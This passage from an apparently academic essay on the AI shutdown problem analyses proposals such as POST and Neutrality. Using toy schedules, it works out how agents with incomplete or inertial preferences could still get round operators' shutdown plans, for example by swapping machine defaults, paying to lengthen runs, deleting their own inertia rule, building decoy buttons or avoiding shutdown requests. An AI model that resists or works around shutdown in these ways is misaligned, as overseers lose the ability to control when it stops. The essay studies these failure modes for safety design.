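The agent also has to judge the plan as a whole, before it knows which machine it will get. If it already knows it is on the old machine, it has a gap between S3 and L5, so it does nothing. On the new machine, it has a gap between L5 and S4. It therefore has no reason to carry out either half of the swap separately.

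The argument can also use several runs in a row instead of uncertainty about a single run. Suppose the agent will use the old machine this week and the new one next week. It works for three days in total under either plan, but makes 8 units under the operators' plan and 9 under the swap. If the designers count length separately for each run, the agent has to treat the two weeks as one plan to see the gain. If they count length across all its runs, the operators' plan and the swap have the same length, and POST allows the agent to prefer the swap outright.

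The odds also have to balance exactly if the agent uses the unanimity test with no upper bound on *K*. If the chance of getting the old machine is 0.51, the full swap raises the chance of a long run from 0.49 to 0.51, and the swap scores worse under some function with a large negative *k*. The random step from the pizza contract solves this. If the agent changes the old machine's default only about 96 percent of the time, the chance of a long run stays at 0.49 and average output still rises by 0.49 units.

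That solution assumes the agent has one definite estimate of the odds. Wentworth and Lorell mention that parties with different beliefs might not find probabilities they both like, though bets or insurance between them might help. The problem is worse for schedules. If some of the agent's utility functions come with an estimate of 0.5 and others with 0.51, the only random draw that balances the odds on both estimates is one that never swaps anything. So an agent with vague beliefs and an unbounded *K* would leave the defaults alone, but as before, it would also be close to useless.

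These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that does one job and then shuts down, but much easier for one that schedules a company's computing jobs, including its own. It foresees many runs, knows roughly which ones would benefit from more time, and can move their end times earlier or later as part of its ordinary work.

### Short-sighted trading and missed gains

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument has an awkward feature, which they call "inconsistent myopia". The two friends consider only the current offer when they trade pizzas, yet they think carefully about all the offers to come when they write the contract. Wentworth and Lorell answer that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight that a short-sighted agent lacks. They also suggest that the argument could be rebuilt for far-sighted traders, using what each pizza is worth as a step towards later trades.

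In the discussion under his post, Petersen adds that the argument assumes not only that the agent is short-sighted but also that it leaves its default only for something it prefers. An agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a different choice rule and avoid the loss without filling the gaps.

Both criticisms can be tested on a sequence of trades. An agent has S3, and someone offers it L5, then S4 if it accepts L5. A short-sighted inertial agent turns down L5 and ends with S3, although two trades would have given it S4. Foresight alone doesn't help, because inertia at the second step is enough to cause the loss. A far-sighted inertial agent predicts that it would refuse S4 once it had L5, so it treats the first offer as a choice between S3 and L5, finds a gap, and keeps S3.

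The charge of inconsistent myopia is fair against the pizza contract, but it does not apply to the two-machine swap. In the swap, the agent looks ahead throughout and never has to accept something its inertia would make it refuse.

Missing a gain is also less serious than suffering a loss, and philosophers treat the two differently. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when it comes up, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. If an agent traded S4 for L5 and then L5 for S3, it would end up with one unit less than it started with, without ever making a trade it preferred to refuse. An inertial agent avoids this loss because it refuses the first trade.

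In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs a harder case, meant to show that rational preferences have no gaps. In terms of schedules, the agent starts with S4 and can pay a little at once to avoid a chain of further offers. If it doesn't pay, it may later have to choose between options it cannot rank, and might pick one worse than something it has just turned down. A cautious agent that can't rule this out works backwards through the chain and pays at the start. An inertial agent can rule it out, because it knows it would keep S4 at every step.

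Gustafsson considers agents that stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, and objects that abandoning the plan would not be irrational when the agent has no preference either way. This objection matters to the question of what rationality requires, but a machine built to keep its default can have a reason to shape that default as long as it predicts that it will keep it.

So no one can force an inertial agent to lose output this way, and Gustafsson doesn't think that missing a sure gain always shows irrationality. If someone offers an endless series of improvements and takes everything back from anyone who accepts them all, even an agent with faultless preferences has to turn one down at some point. An inertial agent that never made the swap would therefore not necessarily be irrational. But the agent can see that the swap is available, and all its utility functions rank it higher,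 which is as clear a reason to act as such an agent could have.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's alternative rule is called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent compares complete plans and discards any plan if it strictly prefers another available one. It may pick any remaining plan that it would not have discarded earlier, when more plans were available. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers agents that use backward induction, including under uncertainty, and doesn't require them to fill their preferential gaps.

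Petersen also argues that the rule doesn't make the gaps disappear in practice when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. An agent that picks one of several acceptable plans will then follow it predictably, but the others were just as acceptable when it chose. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

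The agent's behavior changes slightly when it meets choices it had never considered. Suppose it takes L5 when S4 was also available, and then unexpectedly finds that it can exchange L5 for S3. Under an extended version of the rule it must refuse, because it knew it could have had S4, which is better than S3. It now behaves as if it preferred L5 to S3, so one gap has closed. Petersen proves that this process has a limit. If the options fall into separate groups, with preferences inside each group and none between them, the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. The three schedules form two groups, short and long, so the agent can still choose arbitrarily between S4 and L5 however many surprises it meets.

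These results answer the claim that an agent with gaps must end up as a utility maximizer. They don't protect the operators' schedules. The agent with two machines has four simple plans to choose from:

| Plan | Old machine | New machine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the operators | S3 | L5 | 4 + *k*/2 |
| Swap | L5 | S4 | 4.5 + *k*/2 |
| Always short | S3 | S4 | 3.5 |
| Always long | L5 | L5 | 5 + *k* |

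Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out only one of these, following the operators, because the swap beats it on every function. So the agent still won't do as it was told. The other three are all acceptable, and the gap between "always short" and "always long" remains, as Petersen's argument implies.

Adding inertia makes this worse. The default is now to follow the operators, and the agent leaves it only for a plan it strictly prefers. "Always short" scores lower than the default when *k* = 0, and "always long" scores lower when *k* = −4, so the agent has a gap between each of them and the default. The swap is the only listed plan that it strictly prefers to the default, so it chooses the swap.

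Wentworth complained in the discussion under Petersen's post that the rule just "frontloads all the trammelling". In his view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, which could include making sure that nobody changes the state of the button. Petersen replied that the set of acceptable plans has not shrunk, so no gap has closed in his sense. He also agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's further conditions are needed for that.

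Another commenter there described an agent that can get a better version of what it has only by first trading for something it cannot compare with either version. With schedules, this is the trade from S3 to L5 to S4. Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids staying with S3, since S4 is within reach. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the shutdown day it started with, it ends up with S4, which has the same shutdown day as S3. But the long schedule is in force between the two trades, and operators who lost their access during that time would be stuck with it.

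### Whether the swap costs too much

According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the hope behind POST is that an agent won't spend resources to shift probability between runs of different lengths. An agent that makes the swap could fit this description and still interfere, because the swap leaves the overall probability of each length unchanged.

Thornley replies to the trammelling argument in the discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He argues that making commitments can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. The agent already strictly prefers not to resist shutdown, because resisting uses up resources, and filling gaps won't change that. Thornley described this as new thinking that he was not yet confident in.

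The reply works for a single costly change. An agent that would have to give up a unit of output on both lengths to make a long default more likely already prefers to leave things alone, and commitments about other choices don't affect this. The swap is harder to rule out. Suppose that arranging it takes a tenth of a unit from every run:

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the operators | 3 | 5 |
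| Swap, with effort | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Following the operators is better for long runs and worse for short ones. Neutrality therefore gives the agent no preference for obedience that Thornley's reply could preserve. His assumption that resisting is costly requires some way of cooperating that is at least as good as the swap for *both* lengths. Following the operators would meet that requirement only if the swap reduced output by a full unit. The loss from interfering has to exceed what the agent gains by moving its long runs to where they are most useful.

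The agent's next choice depends on its other principles. If it has only Neutrality and inertia, and the operators' plan counts as the default, it leaves the schedules alone. Under the unanimity test it makes the swap, because average output rises from 4 to 4.4 with no change in the odds. It also makes the swap under Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, which adds up the results for each length, giving 8.8 for the swap and 8 for obedience.

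A commenter who discussed the reply with Thornley doubted that any trained agent would refuse such an offer. The gap would have to be so firm that the agent refused a tiny sacrifice in one kind of outcome even for a huge gain in the other. The commenter imagined a person who can't choose between two things and faces a coin flip between them. If someone offered to add a billion dollars to one and take a dollar away from the other, the person would surely accept. The comparison is imperfect because the gap in POST is supposed to have no limits. But training tends to produce approximations, so a trained agent could still accept the offer when the gain is large.

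The same commenter listed ways in which interference might require no extra effort or resources. An agent may have idle moments with no better use for its computing power. Making up data to mislead its operators can take less work than collecting real data. A shutdown button may need maintenance, so letting it break would take less work than maintaining it. Changing a default can be similarly easy. Some schedules revert to a factory setting unless someone renews them, and an agent that enters the end times for two machines does no more work if it swaps them.

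When the swap is free, a neutral agent strictly prefers it, because short runs improve from 3 to 4 units and long runs stay at 5. The agent can also prefer a change that doesn't keep the odds of a long run the same. Suppose it leaves the old machine alone and, half the time, changes the new machine's default from L5 to S4. Short runs now produce 3.33 units on average instead of 3, and long runs still produce 5, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the change. Yet the chance of a long run has halved, and average output across all runs has fallen from 4 to 3.75. The average for short runs rose only because the agent added some better ones, and it would give up a little output in short runs to do so.

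## When inertia is a rule added to a goal-maximising agent

An agent can also be inertial in only one of its choices. Suppose developers train an agent to produce as much as possible, find that it resists changes to its schedule, and patch this with a rule for the final shutdown choice at stage 2. Under the rule, the agent compares only schedules of the same length and otherwise keeps the default. In everything else it does, including its planning at stage 1, it still aims for the highest total output.

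At stage 2 this agent behaves exactly like the inertial agent with gaps in its preferences, but at stage 1 it does not. It can foresee that S3 would stick and yield 3 units, while L5 would stick and yield 5, so it would give up anything less than 2 units to have L5 as its default instead of S3. Giving up 1.9 units, for example, would leave it with 3.1, which is still better than 3. If it were certain that someone would later offer S4, a default of S3 would lead to 4 units, so it would give up anything less than 1 unit to have L5 instead.

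The default is so valuable partly because of the added rule. An ordinary maximizer that expects someone to offer L5 at stage 2 can wait and accept the offer, so it would give up nothing at stage 1. If it thought the offer had an even chance of coming, it would give up as much as 1 unit. The agent with the added rule would give up as much as 2 units in both cases, because it knows it would turn the offer down.

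### Planning around the rule

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In its setting, a supervisor may replace the agent's chosen action with another. Some common learning algorithms ignore these replacements completely, while others lead the agent to avoid replacements that lower its reward. The inertia rule acts like such a supervisor because it substitutes S3 when the planner would choose L5.

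Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can keep an agent from learning to get around interruptions by choosing the right algorithm. That would only partly remove the incentive to change the default. An agent that overlooked its own inertia would expect to accept L5 later, so it would leave the default alone as long as it expected the offer. If it expected no offer, it would still expect 3 units instead of 5 from a default of S3, and would give up as much as 2 units to change that default.

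An agent that does foresee its inertia can also remove the rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents whose present actions can change how they choose later, and calls an evaluation "realistic" if it correctly accounts for that effect. If L5 is certain to be available at stage 2, a realistic planner would value deleting the rule at 2 units, the same as changing the default.

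### Thornley's theorem at the default-setting stage

Thornley's theorem about button-pressing shows how general this incentive is. Under the theorem, an agent that prefers one state of the button will reliably act to make that state likelier, for instance by cutting the chance of a press from *g* to *f*. The theorem covers acts that change only these odds, not what follows once people have or haven't pressed the button. Thornley assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

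- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** it judges each action by what it predicts it will choose or get afterwards.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't care, in itself, whether it tried to influence the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't mind probability moving between lotteries it is indifferent between.
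- **Transitivity:** if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

The proof shows that each action amounts to a gamble between the same two prospects, one with the button pressed and one with it unpressed, and that the probabilities differ between actions. Better Chances then implies that the agent prefers the action most likely to lead to the prospect it prefers.

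Thornley doesn't discuss defaults, but the theorem carries over if "the short default takes effect" replaces "people press the button". The one mismatch is that a pressed button shuts the agent down at once, whereas an agent with a short default still has a choice to make at stage 2. Backward Induction covers this case because it depends only on what the agent predicts it will choose, even if the agent would like to choose something else. This agent predicts that it will keep S3. Ranking lotteries by expected total output satisfies the other five conditions, so the theorem applies to the planner at stage 1.

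The planner prefers L5 to S3, so it will reliably make the long default more likely whenever it can do so without giving up output, however small the change in probability. The amount of output it would give up depends on the size of the change. Suppose the short default has a 0.9 chance of taking effect and the agent can cut this to 0.1. Expected output rises from 3.2 to 4.8 units, so the agent would give up as much as 1.6 units. In general, it would give up as much as 2(*g* − *f*) units. The incentive can also favor a shorter run. If a second day would spoil some of the first day's work and leave a total of 2 units, the planner would give up as much as 1 unit to get S3.

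The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a gap between S3 and L5, because the agent prefers neither. An agent with complete preferences can rarely avoid the theorem this way. Thornley imagines one that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6. The output planner reaches that maximum because it is indifferent in the 6 pairs where the two totals are equal.

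Thornley also proves that when agents must give something up now to influence a later shutdown, more patient agents will give up more. In one example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it would give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. Impatience weakens the planner's incentive in the same way. Suppose L5 consists of 3 units on the first day and 2 on the second, and the planner values a unit tomorrow at half a unit today. It would then give up as much as 1 unit of first-day output for the long default. A planner that placed no value on tomorrow's output would give up nothing, but it would also be useless for any job that needed preparation.

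Developers could instead try to make the agent dislike interfering, so that the condition about button manipulation no longer holds. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that loses reward for blocking a button might learn to avoid only that, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak for stakes the agent never faced in training. If the aversion subtracts 3 units from the value of interfering, the planner will not replace S3 with L5, which gains 2 units, but will replace it with L7, which gains 4.

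### When nobody has asked yet

Thorstad has a different objection to the theorem, arguing that it describes only the preferences an agent has when nobody has asked it for anything. When Thorstad's dog picks up something foul on a walk, the dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to obey and does so.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, where people may ask the agent to shut down. The request gives the agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so it may then want to shut down. The request also becomes part of the agent's history, so an agent that respects human wishes could mind defying it, even if it would otherwise see nothing wrong with touching the button.

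This is a good reply where someone has made a request, but at stage 1 there may not have been one. Thorstad accepts that the theorem may describe agents well when nobody has asked them to shut down. A dog that always drops things when told to can still eat whatever it finds before its owner notices. An agent that knows it would obey a request may have a reason to avoid receiving one. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem separately requires that agents not try to prevent such requests, and an agent can violate this requirement while obeying every request it receives.

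The reply helps more if the operators announce the schedule and the agent takes this as a warning. Suppose they say a machine must stop after one day, and the agent infers a 10 percent chance that a second day would cause damage worth 30 units. The expected loss of 3 units outweighs the gain of 2, so the agent leaves S3 in place. A factory setting that nobody chose wouldn't give the agent this warning. The announcement also wouldn't deter an agent that plans only for output if the harm didn't reduce output, for example if a second day disturbed the neighbors.

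Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, and argues that imperfect obedience falls far short of ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster. His example is a dog that doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me." Changing a default before anyone has mentioned it requires much less disobedience than ignoring such a warning.

### Fixed preferences or changing ones

In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) contrasts two explanations economists give for why people stick with what they have. One is that people's preferences are fixed but incomplete, and the other is that their preferences change with what they own. Behavioral economists usually assume the second. Mandler objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several people, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision made the person better off and leaves many claims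 about their preferences untestable.

Gerasimou (2015) models the other explanation, in which the same preference relation applies whatever the status quo is. That relation is generally incomplete, and if it becomes complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler adds that people with gaps in their preferences could harm the goals they do have if they chose arbitrarily, and that sticking to the status quo is the most obvious protection, as it was against the money pump. Mandler (2004) sees no reason why this habit should fade. The output planner, by contrast, has good reason to drop its inertia, because it loses 2 units whenever it turns down L5 for S3.

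The planner fits neither explanation. Its preferences are fixed and complete, and only its rule for the last choice is unusual. It fits a more general version of Masatlioglu and Ok's model, in which a default can rule out options even if the agent doesn't compare scores on several criteria. The planner's utility is total output. A default of S3 leaves only short schedules that are at least as good as S3, so it rules out L5 even though L5 has higher utility.

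If preferences change with the default, it is less clear how the agent should judge a default it doesn't have yet. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes this view as a family of preference relations, one for each reference point. The agent prefers S3 to L5 when S3 is its reference point, and L5 to S3 when L5 is. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the agent never has both at once, but they imply opposite choices at stage 1.

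Nebel discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey's case of Erin, who spends years trying to become a great dancer. After many rejections, she turns to painting and trains herself to prefer it. Nebel points out that a preference can be good for someone to have without making the thing they prefer any better. Similarly, the agent can foresee that it would be content with whichever default it gets, so that contentment gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

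### Expectations as the reference point

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) offers a way to settle the conflict. In the model, a person's reference point is what they recently expected to happen. The person's utility is the ordinary value of the outcome plus a sense of gain or loss compared with that expectation, and losses count for more than gains.

To apply this to schedules, treat output on a short run and output on a long run as two different goods. (If they were the same good, moving from S3 to L5 would be pure gain, and there would be no inertia.) Suppose each unit gained adds 1 to the agent's utility and each unit lost subtracts 3, on top of the ordinary value of its output:

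| The agent expected | If it keeps that schedule | If it switches |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | 3 | 5 + 5 − 9 = 1 |
| L5 | 5 | 3 + 3 − 15 = −9 |

The agent keeps whichever schedule it expected, but this inertia has limits. An agent that expected S3 would switch to a long run worth 7 units, which scores 7 + 7 − 9 = 5.

Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a *personal equilibrium* if a person who expects to follow it will want to follow it. Keeping S3 and keeping L5 both qualify. They assume that people with several such plans choose the one with the highest expected utility. They prove that, in a simple version of the model with no uncertainty, this is the plan with the highest ordinary value, because people who get what they expected feel no gain or loss. So an agent that can choose its default before it has formed any expectations will choose L5, and would give up as much as 2 units to get it, just like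 the output planner.

Once the agent has formed an expectation, it behaves differently. If it was sure of getting S3, it would turn down L5 even for free. It would give up to half a unit to stop someone imposing L5, since S2.5 scores 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, the same as L5. If it was sure of getting L5, it would give up to 3.5 units to stop the operators shortening its run, although the second day adds only 2 units. Kőszegi and Rabin find a similar "attachment effect" in shoppers, who will pay more for a pair of shoes if they thought they were likely to get them.

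The answer therefore depends on when an expectation starts to count. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that the relevant expectations begin when a person first focuses on the decision, but admit that it takes judgment to decide which ones are recent enough. If operators tell an agent early on that it will run for a long time, and it comes to expect this, the operators may find it harder to change their minds.

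An agent that judges possible defaults as if it had nothing might choose one and then abandon it, so it couldn't assume at stage 1 that it would keep its default. Masatlioglu and Ok give an example of such a reversal in an older model of loss aversion by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. With nothing as the reference point, a person prefers a mug and $100 to $103 without a mug, but once they own the mug and the $100, they would rather have the $103. The extra $3 hardly matters on top of $100, but it matters more as a gain from what they already have.

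### Telling the agents apart

The main question is which preferences the agent uses at stage 1. We can't tell by watching it keep its default at stage 2, because all of these agents keep their default when the options are S3 and L5. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, someone who leaves a default for another option would also be willing to choose that option if there were no default. Keeping a default reveals much less, since the person might have chosen either option without one.

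What the agent will give up before the default is fixed is more informative. The figures below use the three schedules and, for the last column, the loss-averse agent from the previous example, which is sure of getting the planned default except in the last row:

| Situation at stage 1 | Fixed preferences with a gap | Output planner with added inertia | Preferences that depend on expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
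| S3 is planned, and the agent can get L5 instead | no reason to pay | pays up to 2 | refuses L5 even for free |
| S3 is planned, but someone is about to impose L5 | no reason to pay | welcomes L5 | pays up to 0.5 to keep S3 |
| L5 is planned, but someone is about to impose S3 | no reason to pay | pays up to 2 to keep L5 | pays up to 3.5 to keep L5 |
| No default and no expectations yet | either schedule | L5 | L5 |

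The last row resembles the part of Knetsch's experiment in which people chose freely between two goods. For an agent, a single free choice of L5 would be weak evidence, since an agent with gaps might also pick it. A better test is to raise the short schedule's output to 6 units. The output planner would then switch to it every time, while an agent with gaps would have no new reason to switch.

Testers would also have to check whether the agent foresees its own inertia. Suppose an agent gives up nothing to replace S3 with L5 when it expects someone to offer L5 later. It may have a gap between the two schedules, or it may be an output planner that wrongly expects to accept the offer. Telling the agent that no offer will come should distinguish these explanations, because the mistaken planner would then give up as much as 2 units to make the replacement.

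## The case that the power lies with whoever sets the default

An agent with fixed preferences and a gap between two schedules has no reason to spend resources on securing either one, so someone else makes the choice. An output maximizer would drop S3 as soon as L5 became available, but the inertial agent keeps it, so whoever chose S3 has settled the shutdown day. On this view, the main risk is that the wrong person or machine sets the default.

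This power is partly desirable, because people want to control when an agent shuts down. But the agent treats a default the same way whether its operators chose it, an intruder chose it, or nobody did.

### Choosing from a list

Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies a chooser who goes through a list of options one at a time. The chooser switches to a new option if it is better than the current one and keeps the current one if the two are incomparable. This procedure applies the inertial rule repeatedly, with each winner becoming the next default.

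If the list is S3, L5, S4, the agent starts with S3, turns down L5 because of the gap, and then switches to S4. If the list is L5, S3, S4, it starts with L5 and turns down both of the others. The options are the same, but the agent shuts down after day 1 in the first case and after day 2 in the second. In the other four orders too, the agent ends with S4 if the list starts with a short schedule and with L5 if it starts with L5.

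Under POST, the first item determines the shutdown time, however long the list is. Someone who can't choose the first item may still be able to influence it. If a program shuffled the three schedules, the agent would have a two in three chance of running for one day, because two of the schedules are short. Adding ten more short schedules, however unproductive, would raise that chance to twelve in thirteen.

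If the gap has limits, the order of the items after the first also affects which day the agent shuts down. The earlier agent with *K* = 10 prefers a long schedule to a short one when the long one yields more than 10 extra units. Given the list S3, S12, L14, this agent moves to S12 and stays there, because L14 is only 2 units better. Given S3, L14, S12, it moves to L14, which is 11 units better than S3, and then turns down S12.

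Mu also asks which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could explain them. A choice from one list reveals little about an agent's preferences, because different agents can make the same choice. On the list S3, L5, S4, the inertial agent ends with S4, but so would an agent that ranks S4 above L5 and L5 above S3. If the list started with L5, the second agent would still move to S4, while the inertial agent would keep L5.

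An earlier version, *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2019), concerns the amendment procedure, a kind of vote used in many legislatures, in which proposals are voted on in pairs and the winner faces the next one. Research on how the order of votes can sway a committee goes back to Duncan Black in 1958 and Robin Farquharson in 1969, according to *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020). *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) says the order may depend on the speaker, the government or the dates on which members submitted their proposals. When voters are sincere and someone knows all their rankings, a computer can quickly find an order that makes a particular proposal win, if one exists.

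Steering an inertial agent takes much less knowledge. Anyone who knows that it satisfies POST can make it run for two days just by putting a two-day schedule first.

A strict rule about the order may just shift attempts at influence elsewhere. *No Way Out* (2025) proves that when a committee's policy choices over time don't depend on the agenda, an interest group can make its favored policy more frequent by influencing the committee's decision in as little as one period. The theorem is about committees, so it is more relevant to a board that sets schedules than to the agent, though one decision is also enough to give an inertial agent a long default.

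### Who might set the default

The developer usually sets the default first, because software tends to arrive with its settings filled in. Suppose a unit of output is worth $1 to a customer and the developer charges $1.50 per day of running. A one-day run with 4 units leaves the customer with $2.50 and earns the developer $1.50. A two-day run with 5 units leaves the customer with $2 and earns the developer $3. A developer who ships every copy with L5 as the default earns $1.50 more per run and leaves the customer $0.50 worse off. The agent would keep L5 even if the customer offered it S4, so the customer has to change the setting. A developer who worried more about liability for accidents might ship a short default.

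The organization that deploys the agent can usually override the developer. It receives the output but may not bear all the harm. If the second day disturbs only the neighbors, the organization could choose L5 even when the extra unit is worth less than the neighbors' sleep.

Operators, who look after the machine day to day, have less at stake but easier access. A long default could save them a Saturday trip to restart the agent, and a short one could protect hardware they would otherwise have to repair.

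Another AI system might have the clearest motive to change the inertial agent's default. Companies may let one program schedule the work of others, and that program could be an output planner whose total includes what the inertial agent produces. The planner would then give up resources to replace the agent's default of S3 with L5, just as it would if the default were its own. The designers would have kept this motive out of the inertial agent but not out of the planner, and the inertial agent would keep whatever schedule the planner gave it.

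The operators might also ask the agent to propose a schedule. Its preferences rule out S3 when S4 is possible, but they don't settle the choice between S4 and L5. Its answer would have to depend on something else, such as which option the request mentioned first or which schedules were common in its training. If busy operators approve the proposal without much thought, the agent has set its own default without any motive to do so, and whoever worded the request may have had more influence than the agent or the operators.

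When several of these parties can change the setting, the last change takes effect, and the agent won't defend an earlier choice. Say the operators have chosen S3, an intruder is about to change it to L5, and the agent could make the intruder much less likely to succeed by giving up a tenth of a unit. A neutral agent strictly prefers not to, because it would have a tenth of a unit less under either schedule. The condition that stops the agent from giving anything up to avoid an early shutdown also stops it from giving anything up to protect the schedule its operators chose.

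### When today's schedule is tomorrow's default

A schedule often stays in force until someone changes it, and a change may need more than one person's approval. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study such bargaining in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In the basic model, which they set out in an earlier version (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010), two players repeatedly choose between the same two policies. Their preferences vary with circumstances, so they only sometimes agree. The current policy stays unless both vote to replace it, and the resulting policy becomes the default for the next period.

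The main finding is that players disagree more often than they would if the default did not depend on their earlier decisions. Each may reject a policy they like today because of the default it would set for later decisions.

Here is a small case with invented numbers. An overseer responsible for safety and an operator responsible for output must both approve any change to an agent's schedule. The default is a short run. This week there is an urgent job, so both want a long run, but next week they will disagree:

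| Gain from a long run instead of a short one | Overseer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| This week | +2 | +2 |
| Next week | −3 | +2 |

If the overseer and the operator agree on a long run this week, it becomes next week's default, and the operator will veto going back. The overseer would gain 2 this week and then lose 3, so the overseer refuses, and both miss out on this week's gain.

An expiry clause that returned the schedule to short after one week would solve the problem, because the overseer would gain 2 and lose nothing. But the parties won't always adopt one. If the urgent job were worth 4 to the overseer, the overseer would approve the long run even without the clause, and the operator would veto the clause to keep the long default for next week. Dziuda and Loeper use a case with this structure to explain how lasting defaults can survive even when they are inefficient.

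The default matters next week only if the two disagree then. If both turn out to want a short run, they will switch to one whatever the default is. So if *q* is the probability that they disagree, the overseer's expected loss is 3*q*, and the overseer approves this week's long run only if *q* is below two-thirds. In the general model, a player gets *θ* from one policy and −*θ* from the other, and votes for the first when

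**θ > (δ/2) × (V₂ − V₁)**

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are how much the player values starting the next period with the first or second policy as the default, and *δ* is the weight the player gives to the future. With no future periods, the right-hand side is zero, and players vote for the policy they prefer now.

This bias is self-reinforcing. If *q* is 0.5, the overseer in the two-week case approves the long run. But with more weeks to come, the operator has a reason to keep a long default next week even when a short run would suit both slightly better. That might raise the chance of disagreement to 0.8, and the overseer would then refuse this week. Dziuda and Loeper report in the 2016 paper that players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. In a numerical example from the 2010 version, very patient players almost always vote against each other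 even though they want the same policy 64 percent of the time.

The standard examples come from legislatures. In another version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) describe fiscal conservatives who oppose extra spending in a recession because they expect liberals to veto cuts once the economy recovers. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) gives a similar example about taxes, in which a party that agrees a tax cut is needed may still block it because it doubts it could raise taxes again later.

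A fixed default breaks the link between today's vote and tomorrow's starting point. Dziuda and Loeper prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some fixed default gives the players a higher total payoff than an inherited one if the game lasts long enough. Giving one player sole control also breaks the link, and in some cases each player would rather let the other decide everything than face gridlock. An overseer might still have good reason not to give an operator sole control, since the model measures average payoffs and a single bad run could matter more than the average. The 2011 version adds that the best default may differ with circumstances. For an agent, that could mean a short default in ordinary weeks and a long one in a busy season announced in advance.

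A cautious organization might instead make runs easier to shorten than to extend. For example, a five-member board could require three votes to shorten a run and four to lengthen it. Dziuda and Loeper find that rules like this can backfire. Members who generally favor long runs become more reluctant to shorten one, because lengthening it again would take an extra vote. They suggest that a US budget rule, which requires 60 percent of the votes to raise spending but only a simple majority to reduce the deficit, could make deficits harder to reduce. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) also finds that strategic voting works against any bias built into the rule, and that voting becomes more polarized when a decision requires more consensus or when circumstances change more often.

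These results apply to the people around an inertial agent. In any week, the overseer and the operator can each compare a long run with a short one, and they know they will sometimes disagree. The agent's inertia gives them more reason to contest the default, because the agent will keep whichever one they agree on, whereas an output maximizer would abandon a short default whenever it could. The results don't apply where the operator can change the schedule alone, or where every run starts with a blank setting.

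They don't apply to the agent itself either. The model requires each player to have a number *θ* that measures how much better one policy is than the other, and under POST the agent has no such number for runs of different lengths. So it would not reject a better short schedule this week in the hope of a long default next week. Giving it a vote would still be a mistake, because an inertial agent with a veto would block any attempt to lengthen or shorten the run, even without acting strategically.

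### Vetoes inside the agent

The agent might itself contain something like the overseer and the operator. In the committee model from *Why Subagents?*, one member counts only output on short schedules and the other only output on long ones. The first member prefers S4 and the second prefers L5, so the committee has no preference between them.

Wentworth's main example of such a committee is a financial market. Traders never agree to redistribute their wealth among themselves, so the market as a whole has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another, even though each trader would rather be rich. Similarly, each member of the agent's committee would rather start from a default of its own kind. The vetoes protect a default only once it exists, so something else has to determine the first one. If the part of the agent that plans long projects also fills in the configuration file,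 the agent could start with L5, and the other member could not then change it.

A member that looks ahead might even block a change that does it no harm. Moving from S3 to S4 leaves the long-run member's score at 0, so under Wentworth's rule it allows the change. But it could hold out for a deal, much like the pizza contract, that gives L5 a one-in-four chance and S4 a three-in-four chance. The short-run member would then average 3 units, the same as under S3, and the long-run member would average 1.25. Once S4 is the default, any chance of L5 lowers the short-run member's average, so the long-run member can no longer get such a deal. It therefore has a reason to want S3 as the default, although the agent as a whole strictly prefers S4. The overseer refused this week's long run for the same kind of reason.

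The agent could also have two quite different members, one that always wants the longest run available and one that always wants the shortest, with each using output only to break ties. Both approve a move from S3 to S4, and one of them vetoes any change of length, so the agent's choices among the three schedules are the same as before. Two such members are enough for any number of shutdown times. This version of the agent contains a member that always wants to stay on, and only the other member's veto keeps the agent from switching to a longer run.

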